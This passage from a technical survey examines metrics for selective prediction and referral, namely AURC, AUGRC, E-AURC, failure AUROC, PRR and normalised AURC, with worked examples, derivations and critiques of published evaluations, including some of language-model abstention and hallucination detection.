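Franc and colleagues also treat ties differently from Zhou and colleagues. They order tied cases by position in the data file, while the formula of Zhou and colleagues keeps or refers all tied cases together. Suppose the three most confident of the ten cases have equal scores and one of them is wrong, with the other error still at rank 9. AURC is then 0.164, 0.214 or 0.314 depending on the order in the file, and 0.231 if the tied cases are kept together. Ties at the top are common for scores that count agreement among sampled answers, because every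 question on which all the answers agree gets an uncertainty of zero. *CUSP* uses such a score, and its definition of AUARC does not specify an order for tied cases.

Published values also differ in scale and in what counts as a loss. Traub and colleagues multiply both areas by 1,000, so a printed AUGRC of 4.4 means 0.0044. Zhou and colleagues calculate some areas with an error of 0 or 1 for each case and others with cross-entropy, which depends on the probability given to the correct class. Systems compared within one paper normally share a convention and a test set, but a small difference in AURC between papers may come only from how the areas were calculated. A reader can rule that out only by recomputing both values from each case's confidence and correctness.

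## How base accuracy enters the score

A low area under the curve can mean that a classifier ranks its errors well, or only that it makes few errors. Consider two classifiers tested on the same large set of cases. One is right 95% of the time, but its uncertainty scores are random. The other is right 70% of the time, but it gives every error a higher uncertainty score than any correct prediction, as an oracle would.

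| | 95% accurate, random referral | 70% accurate, oracle referral |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.0500 | 0.0503 |
| AUGRC | 0.0250 | 0.0450 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Wrong machine answers per 100 cases, none referred | 5 | 30 |
| The same, 20% referred | 4 | 10 |
| The same, 30% referred | 3.5 | 0 |

The two systems have almost the same AURC, and the 95% system has a clearly better AUGRC. Yet if a service refers 30% of its cases to an expert who is always right, the 70% system leaves no errors, while the 95% system gets 3.5% of all cases wrong. The two curves cross at a referral rate of about 26%, with the 95% system making fewer errors below that rate and the 70% system making fewer above it. Each area averages over rates on both sides of the crossing, so neither shows which system is better at the rate a service uses.

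The system with 95% accuracy has an AURC of 0.05 entirely because of that accuracy. Referring cases to the expert at random would work just as well, so this AURC is no evidence of a good uncertainty score.

### AUGRC from accuracy and failure AUROC

When each prediction is either right or wrong, AUGRC can be written in terms of accuracy and failure AUROC by counting pairs. As the previous section showed, an error at rank t adds (N − t + 1)/N² to AUGRC. The numerator is the number of pairs that match the error with itself or with a case ranked as less confident, so AUGRC is the total number of these pairs across all errors, divided by N².

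Let a be the base accuracy. The test set then has (1 − a)N errors and aN correct predictions, and the count has two parts:

- Errors paired with less confident correct predictions. There are a(1 − a)N² pairs of an error and a correct prediction, and a fraction 1 − AUROC of them are in the wrong order.
- Errors paired with less confident errors. Any two errors form one such pair, whatever their order, which makes about (1 − a)²N²/2 pairs.

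Adding the two parts and dividing by N² gives:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

The formula leaves out the pairing of each error with itself. These self-pairs add (1 − a)/(2N), which is very small on a large test set. In the ten-case example, with accuracy 0.8 and failure AUROC 9/16, the two terms are 0.07 and 0.02. The self-pairs add 0.01, which gives the total of 0.100 found earlier.

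Traub and colleagues derive the formula by integration and explain it with two randomly drawn cases. They describe AUGRC as the probability that both are errors, or that one is an error and has the higher confidence. That probability is actually twice the AUGRC, so the more confident of the two answers is wrong with probability 2 × AUGRC. For the 95% system this is 5%, because its confidence carries no information. For the 70% system it is 9%, the chance that both draws are errors.

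The second term of the formula is the AUGRC of oracle referral, the lowest value any uncertainty score can achieve with the same predictions. The first term is the increase in AUGRC from imperfect ranking, which also depends on accuracy. Random ranking adds 0.024 at 95% accuracy and 0.105 at 70%, because a classifier with few errors has few pairs of correct and incorrect predictions that can be ranked in the wrong order.

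### Splitting a difference between two systems

The formula can show where a difference in AUGRC comes from. Suppose system A has accuracy 0.90 and failure AUROC 0.80, while system B has accuracy 0.93 and failure AUROC 0.75. B is more accurate but ranks its errors less well.

| | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0230 |
| A with B's accuracy | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.0155 |
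| B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.0187 |

B's higher accuracy improves its score by 0.0075 and its worse ranking worsens it by 0.0033, so B is ahead by 0.0043. The sizes of the two effects depend on the order of the steps. Changing the ranking first worsens the score by 0.0045, and changing the accuracy then improves it by 0.0088. The direction of each effect is the same in both orders, and a careful report would give both results or their average.

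Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, a newer design that treats an image as a sequence of patches. They concluded that the transformers' advantage came from accuracy, and that the two designs ranked their predictions about equally well. In one of their tables, for CIFAR-100, the convolutional network has an accuracy of 73.3% and a failure AUROC of 0.873, and the transformer has 91.6% and 0.903. The same formula gives AUGRCs of 0.061 and 0.011. Accuracy accounts for 95% of the difference if we change it before the AUROC, and 88% if we change it after. The transformer is a much better basis for a referral service, mostly because it makes fewer errors.

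The formula also implies that, for a system like A, a small gain in accuracy lowers AUGRC about 2.9 times as much as an equal gain in failure AUROC. At an accuracy of 0.99 with the same failure AUROC, the ratio is about 21. AUGRC therefore becomes a weaker measure of the uncertainty score as classifiers improve.

### Subtracting the oracle's area

Geifman and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they introduced AURC in 2018. To address it, they proposed the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is the system's AURC minus the AURC of oracle referral for the same predictions. They expected it to allow meaningful comparisons across different problems.

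The oracle's area follows from its risk-coverage curve, which is zero up to coverage 1 − r and 1 − (1 − r)/c above it, where r is the base error. Integrating from 1 − r to 1 gives r from the constant part and (1 − r) ln(1 − r) from the rest:

oracle AURC = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

For small r this is close to r²/2. On a finite test set the exact value is a sum, but the integral is very close to it. Geifman and colleagues obtained 0.04802 from the sum and 0.04800 from the integral for their example network.

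E-AURC fixes the problem in the opening example, where it is 0 for the 70% system and 0.049 for the 95% system. It works less well when neither ranking is perfect, because it still depends on the error rate r. For example, random referral has an AURC of r on average, so its E-AURC is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r).

| Base error | AURC, random referral | AURC, oracle referral | E-AURC, random referral |
|---|---|---|---|
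| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.021 | 0.179 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.478 | 0.322 |

All four scores in the table rank cases no better than chance, yet their E-AURCs differ by a factor of more than six. E-AURC subtracts the oracle's AURC, so the oracle always gets zero, but the value for random referral still depends on the base error rate. That value rises until the base error reaches 63% and then falls.

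Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, made this objection with two hypothetical models that give every case the same confidence, one 20% accurate and the other 80%. They report E-AURCs of 0.318 and 0.178, slightly below the 0.322 and 0.179 that the formula gives. According to Traub and colleagues, Cattelan and Silva reached the same conclusion in 2023 and proposed a rescaled version, the normalised AURC.

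Galil and colleagues needed a measure that accuracy would not distort because they were comparing 523 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of these networks, EfficientNet-V2-XL, was more accurate than another, ViT-B/32-SAM, and had the lower AURC. But no threshold raised its retained accuracy above 95%, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. An operator who needed accuracy above 95% and chose between the two by AURC would have picked the network that could not provide it. The survey's rankings are dated because it covers only models available by 2023, but the algebra still holds.

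The failure of E-AURC cannot be due only to the heavy weight that AURC gives to confident errors, which Traub and colleagues blamed a year later. AUGRC does not have that weighting, yet subtracting the oracle's value from it leaves (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a), which still depends on the accuracy a. By this measure, a 70% accurate classifier needs a failure AUROC of 0.89 to match random ranking at 95% accuracy. The dependence on accuracy disappears only after dividing by a(1 − a), which leaves 1 − AUROC.

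Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between a system's retained accuracy and the oracle's at each coverage. The area of this gap is the E-AURC. They bound the gap by a sum of terms that include poor ranking, noise in the data, the limits of the classifier and chance in the test sample. A positive E-AURC therefore does not always mean that the score is at fault. If each case had the same 5% chance of error whatever its input, no score could beat random referral, so the best available E-AURC would be 0.049 and failure AUROC would be 0.5.

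### Failure AUROC on its own

Failure AUROC does not depend directly on the number of errors, which makes it an obvious candidate for removing the effect of base accuracy from the score. For the same reason, a classifier can raise its failure AUROC by making more errors, provided the new ones are easy to detect.

Galil and colleagues discuss an experiment of this kind by Ding and colleagues (2019). It starts with a real classifier and turns its least confident correct predictions into errors, one after another, without changing any confidence score. The ten-case example starts with errors at ranks 3 and 9. The least confident correct prediction, at rank 10, changes first, and after six changes only the two most confident predictions are still correct.

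| Errors at ranks | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| 3, 9 and 10 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| 3 to 10 | 20% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.360 |

Failure AUROC rises to a perfect score as the classifier gets worse. E-AURC also improves, so it has the same flaw, though it might seem to avoid it. AUGRC gets worse each time the classifier does.

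Galil and colleagues reply that the experiment is artificial, because a real confidence score would change along with the prediction, and that they did not see the effect among the networks they tested. They also argue that the altered classifier has improved in one respect, because its confidence score now separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a user can act on its confident answers without risk.

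The second reply fails when the purpose is referral, because the altered classifier's higher failure AUROC gives the user nothing that a threshold on the original could not. The original classifier was also right on its two most confident cases, so a threshold after rank 2 gives the same answers in both versions. At every other coverage, the altered classifier makes at least as many errors as the original because it keeps all of the original's errors.

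The first reply is stronger, since nobody deliberately corrupts a classifier's predictions when building it. But many methods for producing an uncertainty score do change the predictions, for example by adding a term to the training objective or averaging several runs of the network. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that harms the classifier may add errors that are easy to detect, and so get a high failure AUROC.

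Failure AUROC and the areas also disagree in a real comparison. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to estimate the probability a classifier gives to the true class. The paper that introduced it reported a better failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a simpler method, which takes the highest probability after averaging many runs with random units switched off. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that advantage, but in their tests the simpler method also made the classifier more accurate. Its AURC, where lower is better, was 0.0670 on CIFAR-100, against 0.0727 for ConfidNet. On CIFAR-10 the two were nearly level, at 0.0052 and 0.0053. Traub and colleagues later found the simpler method ahead by AUGRC on both data sets too, so the order does not depend on the heavy weights in AURC.

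### Joint or separate evaluation

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge accuracy and ranking together. A referral system is meant to keep wrong answers from going unnoticed, and it can do this by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. Reporting accuracy beside failure AUROC would show any trade-off between the two, but readers would have to decide how much each should count. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC as the main measure, arguing that it combines the two with a meaningful weighting. Three of the four authors later worked with Traub on the paper that replaced AURC with AUGRC, where they still called for joint evaluation.

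Galil and colleagues want ranking measured separately from accuracy, because a researcher who designs a new uncertainty score and sees AURC fall cannot tell whether the score or the classifier improved. They illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict stock prices. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but it reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor free to skip stocks could follow only the second model's 0.6 predictions and never lose. AURC is 0.05 for the first model and 0.233 for the second, so an investor who chose by AURC would pick the wrong one. Failure AUROC is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. Galil and colleagues say the choice of measure should depend on the task, and a weather forecaster who must answer every day has no use for failure AUROC.

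The two groups are mostly answering different questions. Failure AUROC doesn't count the errors that get through, so it isn't enough for choosing a system to use. The area under an accuracy-rejection or retention curve can improve just because the model became more accurate, so it can't show by itself that a new uncertainty score is better. The weakest part of the case for a single combined score is the claim that its weighting of accuracy and ranking is natural, because that weighting assumes every coverage is equally likely. A hospital that will always refer about 30% of its scans would weight them differently, and can read the error rate at that referral rate directly from the curve.

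### Holding the predictions fixed

A simple experimental design satisfies both requirements. The evaluator runs one classifier on the test set, stores its predictions, and marks each as right or wrong, then ranks this same list by each candidate score. Galil and colleagues define a confidence score broadly enough to include the output of a separate model that has no influence on the predictions.

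When uncertainty scores are compared on the same predictions, accuracy cannot explain any difference between them. The oracle's area is the same for every score, so AURC and E-AURC rank the scores in the same order. AUGRC and failure AUROC also give the same ranking, because the AUGRCs of two scores differ by exactly a(1 − a) times the difference in their failure AUROCs. AURC can rank the scores differently from failure AUROC, but only because it gives more weight to confident errors.

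Jaeger and colleagues report a comparison of this kind that began as a way to save disk space. They stored a network's raw outputs with 16, 32 or 64 bits per number before turning them into probabilities. At low precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1, and the order among those cases is lost. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, they give a single accuracy of 98.8% and these results:

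| Precision | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.693 | 0.0076 | 0.0038 |
| 32 bits | 0.859 | 0.0035 | 0.0018 |
| 64 bits | 0.949 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so the eightfold fall in AURC comes entirely from better ranking. Since 32 bits was the default setting, a new score could beat the ordinary probability in a published comparison only because rounding had made the baseline worse.

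When a method changes the predictions, its score combines its effect on accuracy with its effect on how predictions are ranked by confidence. Jaeger and colleagues fix the network design and training procedure, with some exceptions, and let each method have its own effect on accuracy. This is fair to the methods as complete systems, but it doesn't separate the two effects. To separate them for a method that averages many runs, the evaluator can rank the ordinary network's predictions by the ordinary confidence and by the averaged confidence, then do the same with the averaged predictions. Comparing the scores within one set of predictions isolates the effect of ranking. Comparing the ordinary system with the full averaged system shows what a user would gain by switching.

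For each combination, a report should give the base accuracy, the failure AUROC and the curve itself. Accuracy and failure AUROC determine AUGRC but not the shape of the curve, which can show failures that a single figure for ranking quality averages over. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested scores for deciding when a language model should decline to answer. For one model on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate among its answers down to 15% unless it declined nearly everything. The model gave some wrong answers with great confidence, and those stayed in the retained set at almost every threshold.

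Phillips and colleagues report E-AURC. Base accuracy does not distort their comparisons within each model, because all the scores rank the same answers. They then average the improvements over four models, and if they average plain differences in E-AURC, base accuracy affects the result. The gap between random and oracle referral is about five times as large for a model with 30% errors as for one with 5% (see the table of random referral), so the less accurate models can dominate the average. Reporting the results for each model separately avoids this problem.

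## Oracle and random baselines

A retention curve falls as more cases are referred, even when the uncertainty score is uninformative. A rise in an accuracy-rejection curve is better evidence that the score is useful, but its size is hard to judge. Suppose that referring 10% of cases raises retained accuracy by two percentage points in each of two systems. One system goes from 98% to 100%, the largest gain possible. The other goes from 70% to 72%, which is about a quarter of the possible gain, since oracle referral would have reached 77.8%.

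These comparisons use random referral as the lower reference point and oracle referral as the upper one. Two common measures score a system's area under the curve by where it falls between these points.

### The prediction rejection ratio

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, describe the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which they trace to a 2017 paper and Malinin's 2019 doctoral thesis. Calculating the PRR requires the areas under three retention curves for the same predictions, one each for the actual score, random referral and oracle referral.

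PRR = (random area − system area) / (random area − oracle area)

For the ten-case classifier with errors at ranks 3 and 9, the system area is the AUGRC, 0.100. In a random order each error has an average weight of 0.055, so the random area for two errors is 0.110. The oracle puts the errors at ranks 9 and 10, where their weights are 0.02 and 0.01, so its area is 0.030. The PRR is (0.110 − 0.100)/(0.110 − 0.030) = 0.125, which means the score achieves one eighth of the oracle's improvement over random referral.

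A PRR of 1 means that the score performs as well as oracle referral, and 0 means that it performs the same as random referral. A negative PRR means that the score tends to rank errors as less uncertain than correct predictions, which Malinin and Gales call "perverse". When the errors in the example are at ranks 1 and 9, the PRR is −0.125. Reversing the score would give +0.125, but an evaluator would have to use other data to decide whether to reverse it.

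The random baseline is an average over random orders, and a single random order can fall well above or below it. With two errors among ten cases, the PRR of a random order has a standard deviation of about 0.48, so a PRR of 0.125 is no evidence that the score is informative. With 100 errors among 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is 0.06, and the same PRR would be about two standard deviations above chance.

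### Normalised AURC

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, apply the same idea to the risk-coverage curve. The numerator of their normalised AURC is the E-AURC of the previous section, and the denominator is the E-AURC of random referral:

normalised AURC = (AURC − oracle AURC) / (base error − oracle AURC)

The average AURC of random referral equals the base error. Normalised AURC is 0 for the oracle and 1 for random referral, the reverse of PRR. The ten-case classifier has an AURC of 0.164 and a base error of 0.2, and the oracle's AURC is 0.031. The classifier's normalised AURC is (0.164 − 0.031)/(0.2 − 0.031) = 0.133/0.169, or 0.787.

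A normalised AURC above 1 is worse than random. Moving the error at rank 3 to rank 1 raises the normalised AURC to 1.68, a much bigger change than the fall in PRR from 0.125 to −0.125, because AURC puts more weight on the most confident cases. For right-or-wrong errors, PRR cannot go below −1, but the worst possible normalised AURC rises as the base error falls. On a large test set it is 2.0 at 50% errors, 2.8 at 20% and 4.1 at 5%. A few uncertainty scores that fail badly on accurate models can therefore dominate an average of normalised AURCs.

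Many papers use the name PRR for a ratio computed from the accuracy-rejection curve instead of the retention curve. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is one minus the AURC, so this PRR equals one minus the normalised AURC. The ten-case classifier has a PRR of 0.213 by this definition and 0.125 by the retention-curve definition.

### PRR and failure AUROC

When every prediction is either right or wrong, the PRR from the retention curve contains the same information as the failure AUROC. The formula from the previous section shows why. With base accuracy a,

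AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

Random referral has an AUROC of ½ and oracle referral has an AUROC of 1. The last term is the same in all three areas, so it cancels in both differences:

- random area − system area = (AUROC − ½) × a(1 − a)
- random area − oracle area = ½ × a(1 − a)

Dividing one by the other removes the accuracy:

PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1

The small correction for pairing each error with itself cancels in the same way, so the identity also holds exactly on a finite test set. For the ten cases, it gives 2 × 9/16 − 1 = 0.125. Without ties, this value also equals the gamma from the first section on its scale from −1 to 1.

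The identity confirms Malinin and Gales's statement that PRR does not depend on classification performance. It also means that PRR has the same weakness as failure AUROC. The altered ten-case classifier makes eight errors but has a perfect PRR of 1.

By contrast, the ratio from the accuracy-rejection curve varies with base accuracy except at the two ends of its scale. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a paper on groups of language models that work together, normalises this curve to make the metric "independent of the base accuracy", but only partly achieves this. Suppose a score ranks half of all errors below every correct prediction and ranks the other half at random among them. Its failure AUROC is 0.75 at any base error.

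| Base error | PRR, retention curve | PRR, accuracy-rejection curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Ranking quality is the same in every row, but the ratio from the accuracy-rejection curve falls by a third. The effect is small for accurate models but matters for language models on hard questions, where most answers may be wrong. *PropUQ-MAS* reports both failure AUROC and PRR, and its PRR adds information by giving extra weight to confident errors. If a paper calculated PRR from the retention curve instead, it would duplicate the AUROC result.

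### Errors of different sizes

PRR is more useful when errors differ in size. A forecast of power consumption can be off by a little or a lot, a translation can be partly right, and a model can outline most of a tumour but miss an edge. Failure AUROC needs a cutoff to classify each of these outputs as right or wrong, whereas PRR uses the error sizes directly. The retention curve then shows the total remaining error divided by the total number of cases, and the oracle refers the cases with the largest errors first.

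Suppose a model makes four forecasts that are off by 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. Each of the two scores below ranks them in the ideal order, except for one swapped pair of neighbours.

| Sizes of error, least to most uncertain | PRR | Failure AUROC, cutoff at 1.5 | Failure AUROC, cutoff at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 10 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 10, 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The cutoff determines which score has the better failure AUROC. PRR needs no cutoff, and it is higher for the score that ranks errors of 1 and 2 in the wrong order than for the one that does so with errors of 3 and 10. In general, PRR is the covariance between the size of the error and the case's rank by uncertainty, divided by the covariance between the size of the error and its own rank. One very large error can therefore determine the result, which may not suit the application.

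Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, show that the choice between the two kinds of error can determine whether uncertainty measures differ significantly. They computed PRR twice on 23 data sets whose classes have a natural order, such as wine quality grades, once using right-or-wrong errors and once using the number of grades by which a prediction missed. They compared six ways of measuring uncertainty, pooling the results for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They found no significant difference between the six with right-or-wrong errors, but when they used the size of the miss, the three measures that account for the distance between classes did significantly better than the three that ignore it.

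Malinin and Gales applied PRR to speech recognition and machine translation. They used ensembles of six networks for speech and ten for translation, with reference transcripts and translations as the correct answers. Their best score had PRRs of 0.66 and 0.72 on two sets of audiobook recordings, but only 0.46 for English to German and 0.39 for English to French.

Part of this difference may come from BLEU, the quality measure for translation, which counts overlapping words and phrases between the output and a reference. A good translation that is worded differently from the reference gets a low BLEU score, and if the model is rightly confident in it, the PRR falls. Malinin and Gales point out that agreement with human judgements of quality would be a better test, though more expensive.

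The oracle curves also differed between transcription and translation. Between 55% and 75% of the transcripts were nearly free of errors and a few were very poor, so an oracle could remove most of the total error with few referrals. Translation quality was spread much more evenly, and the oracle did little better than random referral. Meeting recordings, which the speech models transcribed badly, had an oracle curve like translation's. The shape of the oracle curve therefore depends on how the errors are distributed rather than on the task itself. When the oracle curve is close to the random baseline, a high PRR can still mean a small practical gain, which is a reason to print the curves beside the ratio.

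### PRR in benchmarks of language models

PRR has become a standard metric for methods that decide when a language model should withhold an answer. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, reports PRR following LM-Polygraph, a 2025 benchmark of uncertainty scores. PRR values vary widely between tasks. For one Llama 2 model, the entropy of the answer had a PRR of 0.78 on sorting news by topic and 0.11 on school mathematics problems. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which studies the different sources of uncertainty in language models, also uses PRR as its main metric.

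*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest reason for the choice. It examines whether written-out reasoning makes models that read images and text overconfident. Reasoning can change both the answers and the confidence in them, and a metric that mixes accuracy with ranking could not show which had changed. The paper therefore uses PRR as its main metric, to isolate the ranking, and reports AUGRC to measure the whole system's behaviour. The argument over joint and separate evaluation supports using both.

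The calculation differs between papers. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which studies programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, scores each graph by its similarity to a correct one and averages the quality of the retained graphs. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also uses the mean quality of the retained set, at 101 referral rates from 0 to 100%. It gives the empty set a quality of 1, which doesn't affect the PRR because the same constant enters all three areas and cancels. It estimates the random area from 1,000 shuffled orders, although the average over random orders at every rate below 100% is just the mean quality of all answers. The shuffles would be more useful for showing how much the PRR can vary by chance.

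Other papers stop the curve early. *ReDAct* (2026), in which a small language model passes its uncertain decisions to a larger one, computes PRR only up to a referral rate of 50%, so that excessive rejection does not inflate the quality of the remaining decisions. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% for one set of recordings and 30% for another, to match the share of hallucinated transcripts in each. An oracle would therefore have rejected all the hallucinated transcripts just as it reached the cap.

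A cap is sensible if nobody would refer more cases than that, but it changes the number. The ten-case classifier has these PRRs when we average over the referral rates from zero to the cap:

| Highest referral rate | PRR, retention curve | PRR, accuracy-rejection curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| no cap | 0.125 | 0.21 |

The same predictions and score give values from 0.125 to 0.22. The identity with failure AUROC also fails under a cap, because the order of cases beyond the cap no longer counts. If 60% of answers are wrong and the cap is 50%, a score that refers only wrong answers up to the cap gets a perfect PRR, however badly it orders the rest. PRRs from papers that use different caps or curves are not comparable.

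Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, report normalised AURC and PRRs capped at 30% and 50%, although failure AUROC is their main metric. They tested whether uncertainty scores can catch wrong instructions that a language model sends to other software, such as an order to transfer money. One score, the average uncertainty per word fragment, had a mean failure AUROC of 0.74 on each of two groups of tasks, but 0.71 on the two combined. By the identity, this is a fall in PRR from 0.48 to 0.42. The AUROC drop of 0.03 is smaller than the statistical error for a single model, which is about 0.04, but its cause applies to other studies too. A score may rank cases well within each task and still run higher on one task than on another, and a service that uses one threshold for all its cases also needs the ranking across tasks to be right. An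 average of PRRs over separate tasks can therefore overstate the PRR that such a service would get.

### The oracle knows the labels

Oracle referral uses the correct answers, which are not available to any real score. In a two-class problem, a score that perfectly separated errors from correct predictions would give a perfect classifier, because switching every flagged prediction would correct every error.

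An uncertainty score also cannot match the oracle when the outcome is partly a matter of chance. Suppose that half of the cases have a 1% chance of error and the other half a 19% chance, and that nothing in the input distinguishes the cases within each half. The base error is 10%. The best possible score is the exact chance of error, which puts the riskier half first for referral. That half contains 95% of the errors and 45% of the correct predictions. A random error therefore has a higher score than a random correct prediction with probability 0.95 × 0.55, or 0.5225, and the two tie with probability 0.455. Counting ties as half gives a failure AUROC of 0.75 and a PRR of 0.50. The normalised AURC is 0.34.

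No score could achieve a PRR above 0.50 on these predictions, so a score with a PRR of 0.45 would have achieved nine tenths of what is possible. A reader who didn't know this limit might think a PRR of 0.50 was only half of what a score could achieve.

There is a simple formula for this attainable ceiling on a large test set. Let r be the base error, and let d be the average difference between the error probabilities of two randomly drawn cases. Then

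highest attainable PRR = d / (2r(1 − r))

In the example, two random cases have a 50% chance of coming from different halves, in which case their chances of error differ by 0.18. So d is 0.09, and the ceiling is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. If every case has the same chance of error, d is zero and no score can beat random referral. The ceiling reaches 1 only if each case is certain to be right or certain to be wrong given its input. PRR therefore depends as much on the task and the classifier as on the score, which limits comparisons between data sets even though PRR normalizes for base accuracy.

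### What separates a system from the oracle

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between a system's retained accuracy and the oracle's to five sources:

- noise in the labels, which leaves some cases unpredictable for any classifier
- approximation error, because the classifier is too simple or otherwise falls short of the best possible one
- ranking error, where the score fails to order cases by their chance of being correct
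- statistical noise from a finite test set
- practical slack, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift

Leaving aside chance in the test sample, there is an exact way to split the gap at any coverage. Imagine a score that knows each case's true chance of being correct given its input, and keeps the cases with the highest chances. Call the result the best attainable accuracy. Then

gap = (oracle accuracy − best attainable accuracy) + (best attainable accuracy − actual accuracy)

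The second bracket is the ranking regret, which a better score could recover. No score can remove the first bracket for that classifier, but a better classifier or more informative inputs could reduce it. The two-halves example shows how the balance between the two brackets changes with coverage when referral is random.

| Coverage | Oracle | Best attainable | Random | Ranking regret | Remainder |
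|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 91.0% | 90% | 1.0 points | 9.0 points |
| 0.7 | 100% | 93.9% | 90% | 3.9 points | 6.1 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99.0% | 90% | 9.0 points | 1.0 points |

The gap is ten points in every row. A better score could close it by only one point for a service that refers one case in ten, but by nine points for a service that refers half of its cases.

Rabanser and Papernot begin their detailed proof with this same split, then replace the remainder with terms for label noise and approximation error. They state as a theorem that, apart from chance variation in the test sample, the gap is at most the sum of the noise, approximation and ranking terms. The theorem is incorrect for two-class problems as printed in the main text and appendix of the October 2025 version.

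The bound can fail because of its approximation term, which is the average difference, over the retained cases, between the probability that the classifier is right and the probability that the true class is 1. These probabilities are the same for a classifier that predicts class 1, so the term is zero however bad the prediction is. For example, a classifier that always predicts class 1 when that class has a probability of 0.1 for every input is right 10% of the time. At 10% coverage, an oracle would keep only the correct answers and reach 100% accuracy, while the classifier would stay at 10% whatever score is used to rank the cases, so the gap is 0.9. The noise term is 0.1 because even the best classifier would be wrong that often. The approximation term is zero, and so is the ranking term, because all cases are equally likely to be wrong. The bound is therefore 0.1, which is smaller than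 the gap.

The bound can be repaired by measuring approximation error as the shortfall from the best possible classifier, which would be right 90% of the time. The approximation term becomes 0.8 and the bound 0.9, which matches the gap. However, the repaired noise and approximation terms always add up to the selective risk, which is the error rate of the retained set. The gap can never exceed this risk because the oracle's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the repaired bound holds without the ranking term and is less informative than the exact split.

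The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Rabanser and Papernot trained models of different sizes on artificial data and photographs, and found that larger models came closer to the oracle curve. On photographs that several people had labelled, they found lower accuracy-coverage curves for the images where the labellers disagreed most. Both results are plausible, but some of the benefit of size may come from higher accuracy alone, because they summarise the gap to the oracle curve by E-AURC, which depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

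They suggest testing for ranking error by training a second model to predict where the classifier will be wrong. If the second model finds mistakes no better than the classifier's own score, there is probably little ranking regret left. They also conclude that such a classifier is "near the oracle frontier". The two-halves example contradicts this, because its probabilities are exact and no model could improve on them, yet its PRR is only 0.50. Failing to find a better predictor is evidence that a score is near the best attainable curve, and how strong that evidence is depends on the quality of the second model.

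### Two more curves to draw

Random referral is easy to beat and the oracle is usually impossible to match, so neither baseline shows whether a new method is worth the resources it requires. Two further curves help judge this.

One baseline is the curve of a single ordinary network scored by its softmax output, the highest of its class probabilities. Cattelan and Silva call this the natural baseline because it gives the best possible order for right-or-wrong errors when the probabilities are exact. It also needs no extra computation. More elaborate methods do not always beat scores of this type. Ye and colleagues compared semantic entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning, with the plain probability that a language model gives to its one main answer. On all their answerable tasks combined, the plain probability had a mean failure AUROC of 0.76 (a PRR of 0.52), while semantic entropy,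 using exact text matching to test for equal meaning, had 0.72 (a PRR of 0.44).

The other curve uses the new system's predictions but ranks them by the score the model had before the method was added. Like the comparisons on fixed predictions in the previous section, it distinguishes the effect of a better score from that of better predictions. Cattelan and Silva cite a 2023 study in which Feng and colleagues examined networks trained with an additional output for deciding when to abstain. For some leading methods of this kind, Feng and colleagues got better results by discarding that output after training and using the same network's plain softmax score.

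The plain softmax score can also be too weak a baseline. EfficientNet-V2-XL is accurate, but no threshold on this score could bring its error rate below 5%. It is one of several networks with what Cattelan and Silva call a "broken" confidence estimator. Without retraining the network, they rescaled its raw outputs for each image and used the largest as the confidence score. The error rate among retained images then fell to 2% at 55.3% coverage. Across the 84 networks they tested, such changes cut normalised AURC by up to 62%, with at most one labelled image per class used for tuning. Almost any new method will beat the plain softmax curve on a network like this, so the rescaled score is a fairer baseline.

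## What a referral is worth when experts err and cost money

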